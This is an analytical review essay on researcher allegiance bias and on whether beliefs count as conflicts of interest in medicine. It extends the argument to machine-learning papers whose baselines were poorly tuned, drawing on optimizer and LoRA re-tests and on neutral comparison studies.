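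*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) found that three widely used risk assessment instruments predicted reoffending better in studies by their own designers than in studies by others. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) found the same for a larger group of instruments. It compared the odds of a high-risk rating among people who later became violent with the odds among people who did not. The odds were about 6.2 times as high in the violent group in studies by the instruments' designers, and 3.1 times as high in independent studies. For an instrument that is equally accurate for both groups, these ratios correspond to classifying 71% and 64% of people correctly. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators of an instrument disclosed that interest.

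Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, accepted the first of these findings but said its causes still needed clarifying. Skill remains a possible explanation, because originators may train assessors better and apply the scoring rules more consistently. They may also test an instrument on people who resemble the group they used to build it, for whom it should predict best. Researchers can test these explanations by having independent raters rescore the same files and by comparing instruments within the same group of offenders.

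### Designs that could separate the explanations

A trial can separate bias from skill by having different teams deliver the programme and evaluate it. For example, the programme's originators could train and supervise staff in half the schools, chosen at random, while an independent team does so in the other half. A third team, with no stake in the programme, would assign the pupils, measure the outcomes and analyse the data for every school. If pupils do better in the originators' schools, the advantage comes from delivery. The originators could also analyse the same data separately, and any difference between their results and the third team's would measure the effect of analysis.

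Rival proponents of two therapies can run a trial together to compare them. For example, each side might run a clinic offering both therapies, with therapy A leading by 0.3 standard deviations in the clinic run by its supporters and trailing by 0.1 in the clinic run by B's supporters. If the two sides' preferences are equally strong and the patients are similar, A's real lead is the average, 0.1, and allegiance shifts the result by 0.2 in either direction. Using the same outside assessors at both clinics would show whether biased scoring caused that shift. To test for skill, each side could instead supply the therapists for its own therapy at both clinics.

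Falkenström and colleagues recommend this last arrangement, which they call "amicably competitive" teams. Each team tries to show its own therapy at its best, and the organisers match the teams for experience and competence. It works only if neither side can choose weak therapists for the other. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) also count the allegiances of therapists and supervisors as sources of bias, so the organisers need to consider these as well as the lead researchers' views.

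At least one trial has used the two-clinic design. Heimberg, Liebowitz and colleagues (1998) compared group CBT with the drug phenelzine for social phobia at two sites, one known for CBT and the other for drug treatment. Both treatments beat the control conditions, and there were few differences between the sites. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 133 patients in four treatment groups, or about 17 per treatment at each site. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the difference between the sites' results would extend about one standard deviation in each direction, so the trial could easily have missed a large allegiance effect.

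The main practical obstacle is sample size. A trial needs four times as many patients to detect a difference between two clinics' results as to detect an equally large difference between the two therapies. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and the usual 80% chance of detecting it, that means about 3,100 patients instead of about 800. Few psychotherapy trials are nearly that large, so rival teams would probably have to agree on one protocol and pool many smaller joint trials.

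## The medical dispute over whether beliefs are conflicts of interest

Large joint trials by rival teams are rare, so journals and guideline panels mostly have to rely on researchers who already prefer one of the treatments. Journals and panels have rules about conflicts of interest, but people in medicine disagree about whether a preference counts as one.

*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, by Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, describes a lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco in which a Scottish court had to compare money and belief as sources of bias. In 2005 the judge considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to their research.

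Writers in this dispute often conflate three questions: whether beliefs bias results, whether they should be called "conflicts of interest", and whether disclosing them or excluding the people who hold them helps. Someone can consistently think that beliefs cause serious bias but want to call them something else and use a remedy other than disclosure or exclusion.

### The narrow view

Bero and Grundy do not claim that scientists are neutral. They think that all researchers bring their training, theories and experiences to their work, and that personal commitment keeps ideas alive long enough for others to test them. If each of these commitments were a conflict of interest, every researcher would have several, and institutions could do little except collect declarations. They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from an ordinary interest:

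- A person can, at least in theory, eliminate a conflict. An investigator can sell shares in a company but cannot undo their professional training.
- A conflict biases results in a consistent direction, as company funding tends to favour the company's product.
- A conflict can have effects far beyond one person. Tobacco companies paid for enough research on second-hand smoke to distort the published literature.

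These rules also cover conflicts that don't involve money. Someone who reviews a friend's grant application has a conflict, because people tend to help their friends and another reviewer can take over. But Bero and Grundy think personal relationships seldom affect more than the decision at hand.

They also worry that a wider definition could draw attention away from money, for which the evidence of bias is strongest, and make conflicts seem so common that nobody tries to prevent them. It could also lead to people being excluded for their views or experience. They cite an analysis of experts whom the FDA had kept off advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion preceded a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a drug. This is a good reason to distrust loosely worded exclusion rules, although it does not show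 that the excluded experts were unbiased.

In 2018 John Ioannidis and a colleague proposed that nutrition researchers disclose strong dietary commitments, and Bero and Grundy objected. *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (Grundy, Mayes and colleagues, 2020) explains the objection: culture shapes every researcher's eating habits, but the rule could mark non-Western or religious diets as sources of bias and leave other diets unexamined.

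The health lawyer Marc Rodwin reaches a similar conclusion from legal history. The concept of a conflict of interest comes from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees whom others entrust with their affairs. Rodwin writes in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018) that a conflict exists when someone with a duty to serve a party or perform a role also has incentives or competing loyalties that encourage them to breach that duty. A doctor who sells the medicines they prescribe has a financial conflict. A doctor who enrols their own patients in a trial has loyalties divided between the trial's aim of producing knowledge and the treatment's aim of benefiting the patient.

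Rodwin accepts that beliefs can bias research but replies that the law has never treated every bias as a conflict of interest. Researchers reveal their theories in their publications, where colleagues can challenge them, but until recently outsiders usually could not discover a researcher's financial ties. Science also benefits when researchers hold different theories, but it loses nothing if they have no financial stake in the answer.

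Rodwin considers ambition a weaker source of bias than money, because a researcher can build a career by publishing whatever a study finds. But where favourable results are easier to publish, ambitious researchers also have a reason to prefer one conclusion. The argument also does not apply to a therapy's originator, whose reputation depends on whether the therapy works.

Rodwin suspects that some supporters of a wider definition want weaker rules on financial conflicts. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, for example, argued against compulsory disclosure in a 1993 article that called conflict of interest "the new McCarthyism in science". The argument is that if everyone has conflicts, there is no reason to single out people with industry funding.

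### The broad view

That suspicion does not apply to the best-known defenders of the broad view, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, who want stricter rules. *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2017) defines an interest as a value, goal or obligation that comes with a social relationship or practice, and a conflict as competition between two or more interests. The definition does not mention money, so Wiersma and colleagues see no reason why a religious belief or a desire for status could not conflict with a professional duty.

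Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues also argue that money and other motives are hard to separate. Drug companies recruit respected doctors as "key opinion leaders" by offering both fees and recognition as experts. In *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (2018), a debate with Rodwin in the *BMJ*, they suggest that a payment of $1,000 or a free flight matters less to a well-paid doctor than the status of the invitation. If so, a rule that covers only the payment misses much of the company's influence.

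Their examples of harm are less convincing as evidence of biased results. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left African-American men with syphilis untreated to satisfy their scientific curiosity. This shows that researchers can do terrible harm to participants without a financial motive, but not that curiosity distorted the findings. Another example is the US ban on public funding for embryonic stem cell research, which they attribute to Christian beliefs about the embryo. But people can disagree about an embryo's moral status and still agree about what an experiment found.

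Wiersma and colleagues answer the narrow view point by point:

| Objection to the broad view | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can remove a belief | A committee can still ask about it, discuss it or limit a member's vote. Even if beliefs needed different remedies, they could still be conflicts |
| Attention to beliefs distracts from money | This fear rests on "anxiety rather than evidence", and studying both could strengthen the rules on both |
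| Institutions may exclude people unfairly | They should apply the rules fairly, and should not exclude people automatically |
| Declarations invade privacy | Institutions can ask only where the interest is relevant and restrict who sees the answer |
| Nobody can measure a belief | A sum of money does not measure influence either, since small gifts can change attitudes |

The last reply is good, because a declaration that a doctor "receives funding" from a company could mean thousands of dollars in personal fees or a grant to the department. But the reply about distraction shows only that nobody has tested the claim. It does not establish what would happen if twenty authors listed their beliefs alongside their payments on a journal's form.

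In *A typology of nonfinancial conflict in population health research*, Galea (2018) applies the broad view to population health researchers, sorting the pressures on them into career advancement, membership of disciplinary networks, and ideology. However, Galea does not firmly support the broad view, and leaves open whether "conflict" is the right word and whether declaring these biases would improve science.

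In 2010, Gordon Guyatt, who studies how to write clinical guidelines, and colleagues made a more specific proposal, which Rodwin quotes. They say a panel member has an important intellectual conflict if they wrote an original study, or hold a grant, that bears directly on a recommendation. For example, a researcher who has run a trial comparing two treatments for blood clots would have a conflict when a panel decides which treatment to recommend. Having served on an earlier guideline panel is a less important conflict. This proposal avoids much of the vagueness Rodwin complains of, because authorship is on record and the rule applies only to a particular recommendation.

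### What the label "non-financial" covers

Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues, in the *Danish Medical Journal* in 2026, divide non-financial interests into four types.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Loyalty to a profession or specialty and its methods | Physiotherapists and surgeons disagree about how to treat arthritis of the knee |
| Intellectual | Investment in a theory or line of research | A researcher rates the quality of their own study in a systematic review |
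| Ideological | Religious, cultural or political commitment | An opponent of abortion studies its safety |
| Personal | Relationships, experience of illness, or desire for fame or promotion | A reviewer judges a close collaborator's paper |

The types overlap, and researcher allegiance can belong to two of them. A therapist's preference for a therapy they trained in is partly professional, and a researcher's preference for a therapy they developed is also intellectual. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues treat money and belief as two ends of a spectrum. For example, a scientist who discovers a receptor involved in cancer may believe strongly in its importance and also expect grants, promotion and income from a patent.

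*A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest* (2022) divides interests into four individual types and three institutional ones. It recommends judging whether an interest amounts to a conflict by its relevance, nature, size and recency. That test suits payments better than beliefs, which have no amount or date.

Grundy and colleagues studied how people use the label by examining 99 articles and 20 policies and interviewing 16 people who had written on the subject. The examples they found included religious beliefs, rivalry, and grief over a pet rabbit, which an editor of the *BMJ* disclosed in 2001 when explaining a decision not to publish animal research.

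Some of the interests on the list are plainly financial, such as company-paid meals, consulting fees too small for the reporting rules, and a doctor's income from the procedure under review. Another is testing one's own treatment while selling training, books or manuals for it. A treatment's originator who declares this as a "non-financial" interest discloses it but hides that it is financial.

The interviews also suggested that people used "conflict of interest" to describe other kinds of problems. One participant complained that specialists had written a guideline on high blood pressure without primary care doctors, who would have made different recommendations. Another described "gangs" of frequent collaborators who voted as a bloc. The obvious remedies, a more varied panel and better voting rules, don't require anyone to declare a conflict.

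Grundy and colleagues conclude that policies should name each problem directly and keep "conflict of interest" for material interests and competing obligations. Their sample shows the range of ways people use the label, but not how often they misuse it. Grundy and Bero, who was also one of the researchers, had already argued for the narrow view, so they had an intellectual interest of the kind they were studying.

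### A therapist who tests their own therapy

Suppose a psychologist invents a therapy for panic attacks, teaches it to other therapists for a fee, and runs a trial comparing it with CBT. The table shows what each position implies about the psychologist's interests.

| Interest | Bero and Grundy | Rodwin | Wiersma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching fees | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
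| Belief that the therapy is better | Ordinary interest | Possible bias, but no conflict | Conflict, if it competes with the duty to test fairly |
| Reputation as the inventor | Ordinary interest | Unclear | Conflict |

The fees are a conflict of interest under all three positions, as shares in the company would be for an AI developer's staff. The psychologist could stop charging, but a pause during the trial would not remove the financial interest, because a good result would increase demand for the courses afterwards. The psychologist would have to give up future income from the therapy too.

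Even if the psychologist does so, the belief and the reputation remain, and Bero and Grundy's rules exclude them less clearly than Bero and Grundy suggest. They argue that personal interests bias research in unpredictable directions, since a scientist can seek glory on either side of a question. That is true of ambition in general but not of allegiance. Antipsychotic trials funded by Eli Lilly favoured one drug and those funded by Janssen favoured another, yet anyone who knew the sponsor could predict the direction. Anyone who knows who invented a therapy can make the same kind of prediction.

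The rule about reach does not clearly exclude allegiance either. One psychologist has far less influence than a drug company, but a school of therapy can train many of the researchers who later test its methods. The remaining rule is about removal. The psychologist cannot stop believing in the therapy, but that affects which remedies an institution can use and has little bearing on how great the risk of bias is.

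Rodwin's position is unclear because parts of the argument conflict. In the *BMJ* debate, Rodwin lists reputation, and wanting a result that supports one's earlier findings, as intellectual interests outside the legal definition. But in the longer article, Rodwin counts posts that bring authority or honour as rewards that can create a conflict. Rodwin also writes there that a researcher who evaluates a framework close to their own work is in effect judging that work, and so has divided loyalties. By that standard, the psychologist has a conflict even without earning any money.

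In practice the two sides might design much the same trial. Wiersma and colleagues would want the psychologist to declare the interest and have limited control over the trial. Bero and Grundy would want people with opposing views involved. Either approach could lead to a trial in which the psychologist trains the therapists who deliver the new treatment, CBT specialists supervise the CBT, and outsiders score and analyse the results.

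The choice of term would matter more on the journal's disclosure form. Under the narrow definition, a therapy's unpaid inventor could truthfully report no conflicts of interest, and a reader who read only that line would not learn who had invented the therapy. A journal that adopts this definition therefore needs to ask about allegiance separately.

### How good the evidence of bias is

Few people in the dispute deny that beliefs can bias research, but for most kinds of belief there is little evidence on how often this happens or how large the effect is. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues list studies suggesting that peer reviewers judge results more harshly when they conflict with their own views and favour authors in their professional networks, and that specialists favour their own specialty's treatments. They caution that these studies are few, observational and rarely repeated, and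 that the causation may be reversed.

They also describe the extreme case of William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects and became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did too. He falsified data to support this belief and lost his medical licence. The case shows that conviction can lead a researcher to commit fraud, but not how often this happens.

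Dozens of meta-analyses link researcher allegiance to the results of psychotherapy trials, though part of the link may come from skill or from real differences between therapies. The claim that financial bias is better documented than non-financial bias is therefore true in general, but much less true of allegiance. No comparable body of evidence exists on authors' religion, politics or diet, and a finding about therapists who test their own therapies does not justify asking every author about their faith.

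*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025), in *BMC Medical Ethics*, seems to show a consensus for the broad view. Of the 206 publications reviewed, 198 (96%) treated competing non-financial interests as conflicts of interest, and 7 argued that they were not. Of the 198, 150 (76%) recommended that institutions manage these conflicts.

These figures are counts of opinions. Editorials, letters and similar pieces made up 45% of the publications, and the review classed all 43 quantitative studies as being about journals' policies or compliance with them. The search also favoured the broad view, because it looked for papers that databases had filed under "conflict of interest". A researcher who thinks beliefs are not conflicts may write about them under another heading, such as bias. The review acknowledges this problem.

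An independent review by Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth covered 190 publications, including 72 that were also in the *BMC Medical Ethics* review, and also found that most supported the broad view. Support for managing these interests was 55%, compared with 73% when the *BMC Medical Ethics* team calculated its own figure in the same way. But counting published opinions cannot show whether beliefs bias results, and the second review probably shares the first one's tendency to miss papers that avoid the term.

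### What institutions do

Many institutions have adopted rules on non-financial interests although the dispute is unresolved. Roughly half of medical journals required authors to disclose such interests in studies published between 2016 and 2021, according to Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues. The rules vary widely. Grundy and colleagues found that some journals ask about membership of a school of thought and others about "anything that affects objectivity".

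The most widely used disclosure form comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. It has 12 items on financial interests and one on "other financial or non-financial interests", but doesn't explain what counts as a non-financial interest. In a study of 200 clinical trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed non-financial ones. Financial interests may be more common, but very few of the psychotherapy trials with signs of allegiance disclosed it, which suggests that non-financial interests are heavily under-reported.

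Under Cochrane's rules, someone who co-wrote a study that might belong in a review cannot extract its data, assess its risk of bias, grade the certainty of its evidence or decide whether to include it, but they can help with the rest of the review. This keeps their expertise available, and no one has to judge how strongly they believe in their results. But the rule covers only authorship, so a therapist who has taught a therapy for twenty years without publishing a trial of it could still rate every trial in the review.

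Guideline panels tend to go further, because a few people's votes can affect the treatment of many patients. Grundy and colleagues cite a warning, from a study of mammography guidelines, that organisers might be able to pick a panel likely to make a particular recommendation. Several US medical societies and the World Health Organization (WHO) have policies covering intellectual as well as financial conflicts. Panels disclosed non-financial interests in 35 of 176 WHO guidelines (20%).

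The US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests and other preventive care, asks members to disclose "strongly held beliefs" that would make it hard for them to work on a topic. One member who disclosed such beliefs, publications and grants related to prostate cancer took no part in the discussion or the vote. The public disclosure did not specify the beliefs, so readers could not tell whether the excluded member supported or opposed screening.

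NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the UK's health service, has used a wider definition. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest* (2015), a "personal non-pecuniary interest" could include a clear opinion about a treatment that someone had reached as the conclusion of a research project. A researcher who runs an excellent trial and reports that the treatment works would then have an interest to declare. (NICE issued a newer policy in 2018.)

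Rules like these can penalise people for following the evidence. One of Grundy and colleagues' interviewees could understand excluding a committee member who opposed a drug without data, but objected to calling a view a conflict of interest when published data supported it. Others said that committees had excluded them or their colleagues for publishing criticism of companies or professional associations. Guyatt's definition has the same drawback, but it applies equally to researchers whose trials favoured a treatment and those whose trials did not.

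### Whether disclosure or exclusion helps

Disclosure leaves the bias in place and relies on readers to allow for it. The *BMC Medical Ethics* review lists several reasons to doubt that they can. Readers may not know how far to discount a result, and a long list of beliefs could hide an important payment. Authors may also feel freer to follow their preferences once they have declared them, an effect called moral licensing. Of the 150 publications that called for management, 83 discussed other measures as well as disclosure, and 41 relied mainly or entirely on disclosure.

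Most of these doubts apply to financial disclosure too, but privacy is a greater concern with beliefs. Some organisations do not ask about religion or illness for privacy reasons. One suggestion is to require disclosure only when a belief is relevant to the topic, could make a substantial difference and is unlikely to change. A simpler idea, from a Danish debate about male circumcision, is for authors to state their position on the procedure, which is what readers need to know, and keep their religion private.

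Excluding people removes their knowledge as well as their influence. The people who know a treatment best have usually published on it, worked with others who study it and formed a view. A panel without them might misunderstand the trials, and its remaining members would still have beliefs of their own. Panels also may not follow exclusion rules. Rodwin cites a 2013 study that reported low compliance with a new policy on conflicts when a US guideline panel voted on treatments for blood clots.

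Bero and Grundy instead propose reflexivity, a practice from the social sciences in which researchers examine how their background and position might affect their work. For a grant panel, for example, each prospective member would write a short statement of their background and interests, and the organisers would use these statements to choose members with contrasting views. The panel would later publish a summary of how its membership had affected its decisions. The rules for financial conflicts would be stricter. The chair would have none, fewer than half of the members could have any, and those members would leave the room for the applications concerned.

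Publishing a summary of the members' positions is a form of disclosure, so this approach is closer to the broad view than the argument over terms suggests. A practical weakness is that organisers must decide which differences matter. A panel can vary in age, sex and discipline and still consist entirely of people who favour the same therapy. Bero and Grundy give examples of laboratories that have used reflexivity but no evidence that it makes results less biased.

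Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues recommend that the medical editors' committee revise its form to specify which non-financial interests authors should report. For studies of treatments, the committee could ask authors whether they invented the treatment, trained in it, teach it or have published earlier trials of it. Readers could check the answers, and authors would not have to reveal their religion or judge how biased they are. Raters already look for much the same facts when they assess allegiance in psychotherapy trials, so the answers would also help researchers measure how much allegiance affects results.

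## New machine-learning methods re-tested by other teams

Asking machine-learning researchers whether they invented the new method in their paper would tell readers little, because they nearly always did and say so. They also test it themselves. A typical paper describes a new way to build or train a model, tries it on a few standard datasets, and compares its scores with those of older methods (baselines). Researchers sometimes copy the baselines' scores from earlier papers, but often they run the baselines themselves, like a therapist supervising both their own therapy and its rival.

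Every method has settings that researchers must choose before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far a model's weights (its internal numbers) move at each training step. Researchers choose these settings by trial and error, a process called tuning. They tune their own method for months while developing it, but may run the baseline they compare it with using settings from an old paper.

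### How extra tuning produces a gain

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies from one configuration of settings to another in a bell-shaped pattern with a standard deviation of one point. The best score rises with the number of tries:

| Configurations tried | Best score, on average, above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 points |
| 5 | 1.16 points |
| 10 | 1.54 points |
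| 20 | 1.87 points |
| 100 | 2.51 points |

If researchers try 20 configurations of their own method and 2 of an equally good baseline, and report the best of each, their method will appear 1.3 points better on average. It will also win 91% of the time, because each of the 22 runs is equally likely to be the best and 20 of them use the new method. The benefit of extra tries diminishes quickly, so even moderate tuning of the baseline removes much of the false lead. With 100 tries against 20, the lead is only 0.64 points.

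Whether the 1.3-point gain would persist on new data depends on why the configurations differ. If some learning rates suit a method better than others, anyone who uses the published settings will get the gain, but it will disappear once somebody tries 20 configurations of the baseline. The scores may instead differ by luck, through the random numbers that start each training run or the particular examples in the test data. In that case, the gain will disappear when anyone repeats the two winning configurations with new random numbers and new data. If half the variance comes from real differences between configurations and half from luck, about 0.65 points would persist.

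*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the part of a chosen configuration's score that is due to luck the "winner's curse". Researchers can reduce it by choosing the configuration on one set of data and reporting its score on another, but this does not correct for an under-tuned baseline.

### Re-tests from 2017 to 2020

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic tuner on the LSTM, a standard language model design from 1997, and on two newer designs. The table shows the perplexity of models with 24 to 28 million parameters on a standard body of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

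| Design | Best earlier published result | After Melis and colleagues' tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design went from last to first. Some of its improvement came from changes to the model as well as to its settings, and Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured it. They thought it more likely that the highway network's originators had already tuned that network heavily, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Luck explains little of the change, since results varied by only about 0.4 points when they retrained the winning configurations with new random numbers.

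Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, studied image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. With enough tuning and restarts, nearly all the versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original paper on the technique. The top-scoring version varied with the number of configurations each was allowed, so Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting the spread of results and not just the best.

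In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) could reproduce only 7 of 18 recent neural methods for recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Simple methods, given 35 tuning trials each, often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody had a hit rate of 54%, compared with 42% for a neural method. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural methods.

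Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found marginal improvements at best. One widely cited paper had built its method on a stronger image network than its rivals used. Before any further training, that network scored 48.7% on one standard dataset, compared with 41.1% for the rivals' network. Most papers had also used the test data to pick their best model, which inflates reported accuracy through chance gains that do not carry over to new data.

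### Faster training of language models

The most thorough recent re-tests concern optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Developers of newer optimizers have claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the long-time standard, and in one case 3 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text to match the new optimizer's results with 10 billion.

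Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested the optimizer AdamW and ten rivals. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and trained a small model up to twice as fast. An optimizer that was twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 settings might therefore be no faster than a properly tuned AdamW.

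Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Its best value was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. So Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, in three stages:

1. On small models, they varied one setting at a time over a grid of values, kept any change that clearly reduced the error, and repeated this until nothing helped.
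2. On larger models, they re-tuned only the settings whose best value had changed with the size of the model or the amount of text.
3. For the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the trend in the smaller ones.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the faster optimizers no longer improved scores on tests such as reading comprehension. The earlier claim closest to the re-test was a speed-up of 1.4 times, from one of the few papers that had tuned its baseline independently. This would be expected if weak baselines had produced the larger claims.

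The finding that the newer optimizers' advantage shrinks as models grow is less secure. Wen and colleagues checked the predicted settings for the largest model with a full search, but only for AdamW. If the predictions were worse for the newer optimizers, the comparison would have understated their advantage. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that something like this happened. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as a model grows, and applied them to AdamW and three newer optimizers. The newer ones stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With scaling rules that suit AdamW, Muon, the best known of the three, fell to less than 1.1 times as efficient at the largest size.

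Small mistakes in the settings matter so much because language models improve slowly with more computation. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in a model's error can correspond to a 40% difference in the computation needed to reach that error.

| Source of the estimate | Model size (parameters) | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier claims | Up to 1.5 billion | About 2 |
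| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | About 1.4 |

Some of the same researchers then proposed a method of their own, Hyperball, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Hyperball replaces weight decay by holding the overall size of each block of weights constant. They report that Muon with Hyperball is 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. This supports part of Qiu and colleagues' criticism, since both teams attribute the shrinking advantage to weight decay.

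Hyperball itself now needs testing by another team. Wen and colleagues also report results from a public benchmark that fixes the model and the data and counts training steps. Hyperball gave Muon almost no benefit on this benchmark. Muon with Hyperball and a tuned version of ordinary Muon both took 3,325 steps, and their errors differed by less than 0.001. Hyperball helped AdamW more, cutting the steps from 5,625 to 4,875. The benefit to Muon may be larger in bigger models or longer runs.

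Muon's advantage over AdamW also held up in a small re-test by another team. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on each of four tasks, two with text and two with images. They ran the chosen configurations five times with matched random starts, and looked at the test data only once, after fixing everything else. Muon had the lower error in all 20 pairs of runs, by an average of 5–7% on text and 12–26% on images.

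Those runs used equal amounts of data. Muon does more work at each step, and on this hardware it processed data at less than half AdamW's speed. With equal time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on text. Akhtar and colleagues used very small models and a basic version of Muon, and better software reduces the extra time Muon needs, so the result is weak evidence about large-scale training. Wen and Qiu and their colleagues mostly left this extra time out of their speed-up figures because they said good software makes it small.

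### Other re-tests from 2026

LoRA adapts a large language model to a task with little compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Researchers have published many variants of LoRA and reported large gains. They claimed that one variant beat LoRA by 37.2% on commonsense questions and that another beat that variant by a further 40%.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers on variants of LoRA had tuned their methods. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned all three main settings. Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The methods' best results were within 1–2% of each other. For one model on mathematics problems, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 percentage points apart.

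The methods did need different learning rates, in one case ten times lower than plain LoRA's. A comparison at a single rate therefore favors whichever methods work best near that rate. Lee and colleagues found a mathematical reason for the different rates. Some variants start training where the error changes more sharply as the weights move, so large steps overshoot.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports similar results on a set of language-understanding tasks. Plain LoRA's average score rose from 55.2 at the lowest learning rate to 79.7 at a higher one. Only one variant, RaSA, clearly beat plain LoRA's best score, with 81.4. A paper that tested only very low learning rates could have reported large gains over plain LoRA for several variants.

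Three other studies show what happens when researchers improve the baseline:

- *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) corrects its authors' own earlier analysis. Against an untuned baseline, their method had gained about 41 points on three sets of sound recordings. Against the best tuned baseline, the gain was 18 to 19 points on two of the three, which is less than half as much but still large.
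- *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares baseline scores stored in a public collection of models with those of freshly trained ones. About a fifth of a gain over a stored baseline remained after retraining. In the four cases the researchers had selected, the stored scores were 12.8 points too low, and an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. In 13 cases they had not selected, the stored and fresh scores differed by an average of only 1.4 points.
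- *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses software to build the baselines, so that their quality depends less on anyone's effort. They matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of 36 tasks, which leaves 24 on which the published method kept its lead.

The second study shows that selection can exaggerate gains even when nobody favours a method. Researchers who look for the largest gains over stored baselines will tend to find cases where the baseline is too low.

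Weak baselines remain common in machine-learning research on graphs, which represent networks such as molecules or social ties. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it examined gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. This figure probably overstates the problem, because one bad result is enough to count a paper, and the best of many published scores is partly luck. But many of the gaps were large. In 38.5% of cases, the best published score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the leading method.

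Researchers can under-tune a rival method unintentionally. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) introduces two versions of the Muon optimizer and compares them with an earlier version, AdaMuon. The team searched for good AdaMuon settings on its smallest model and adapted them for the next size up, but lacked the resources for a broad search on the largest. *AMUSE* (2026), which introduces another optimizer, takes the settings for eight rivals from a separate benchmark and tries 45 configurations of a ninth. Borrowed settings may not suit a new set-up, but the team introducing AMUSE did not choose them itself.

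### Neutral comparison studies

A more general remedy is to leave the comparison to people who did not invent any of the methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 papers from seven journals on classification, the task of sorting cases into categories. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none of these reported that it did worse than existing ones. Only about a third of them claimed outright superiority, and the rest said the method was competitive or had some other advantage. The other 12 compared existing methods, and five of them found no clear winner.

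Boulesteix and colleagues give several reasons besides tuning. Authors look for a programming error when their new method scores badly, but tend to accept a bad score for a baseline. They may also try several datasets and report those on which their method does well. Publication bias can also make new methods falsely appear better than existing ones, if teams do not publish their failures.

Boulesteix and colleagues consider a comparison neutral if it is the paper's main purpose, the authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the methods, data and measures on rational grounds. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier would be less neutral than someone who had used several of them as a consultant.

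In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured how much results depend on whether the testers are neutral. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a device that reads chemical marks on DNA. For each pair of methods, they compared the result in the paper that introduced the newer one with results in later papers by people who had invented neither. Like Oostrom's comparison of the same drugs under different sponsors, this rules out the explanation that originators test better products.

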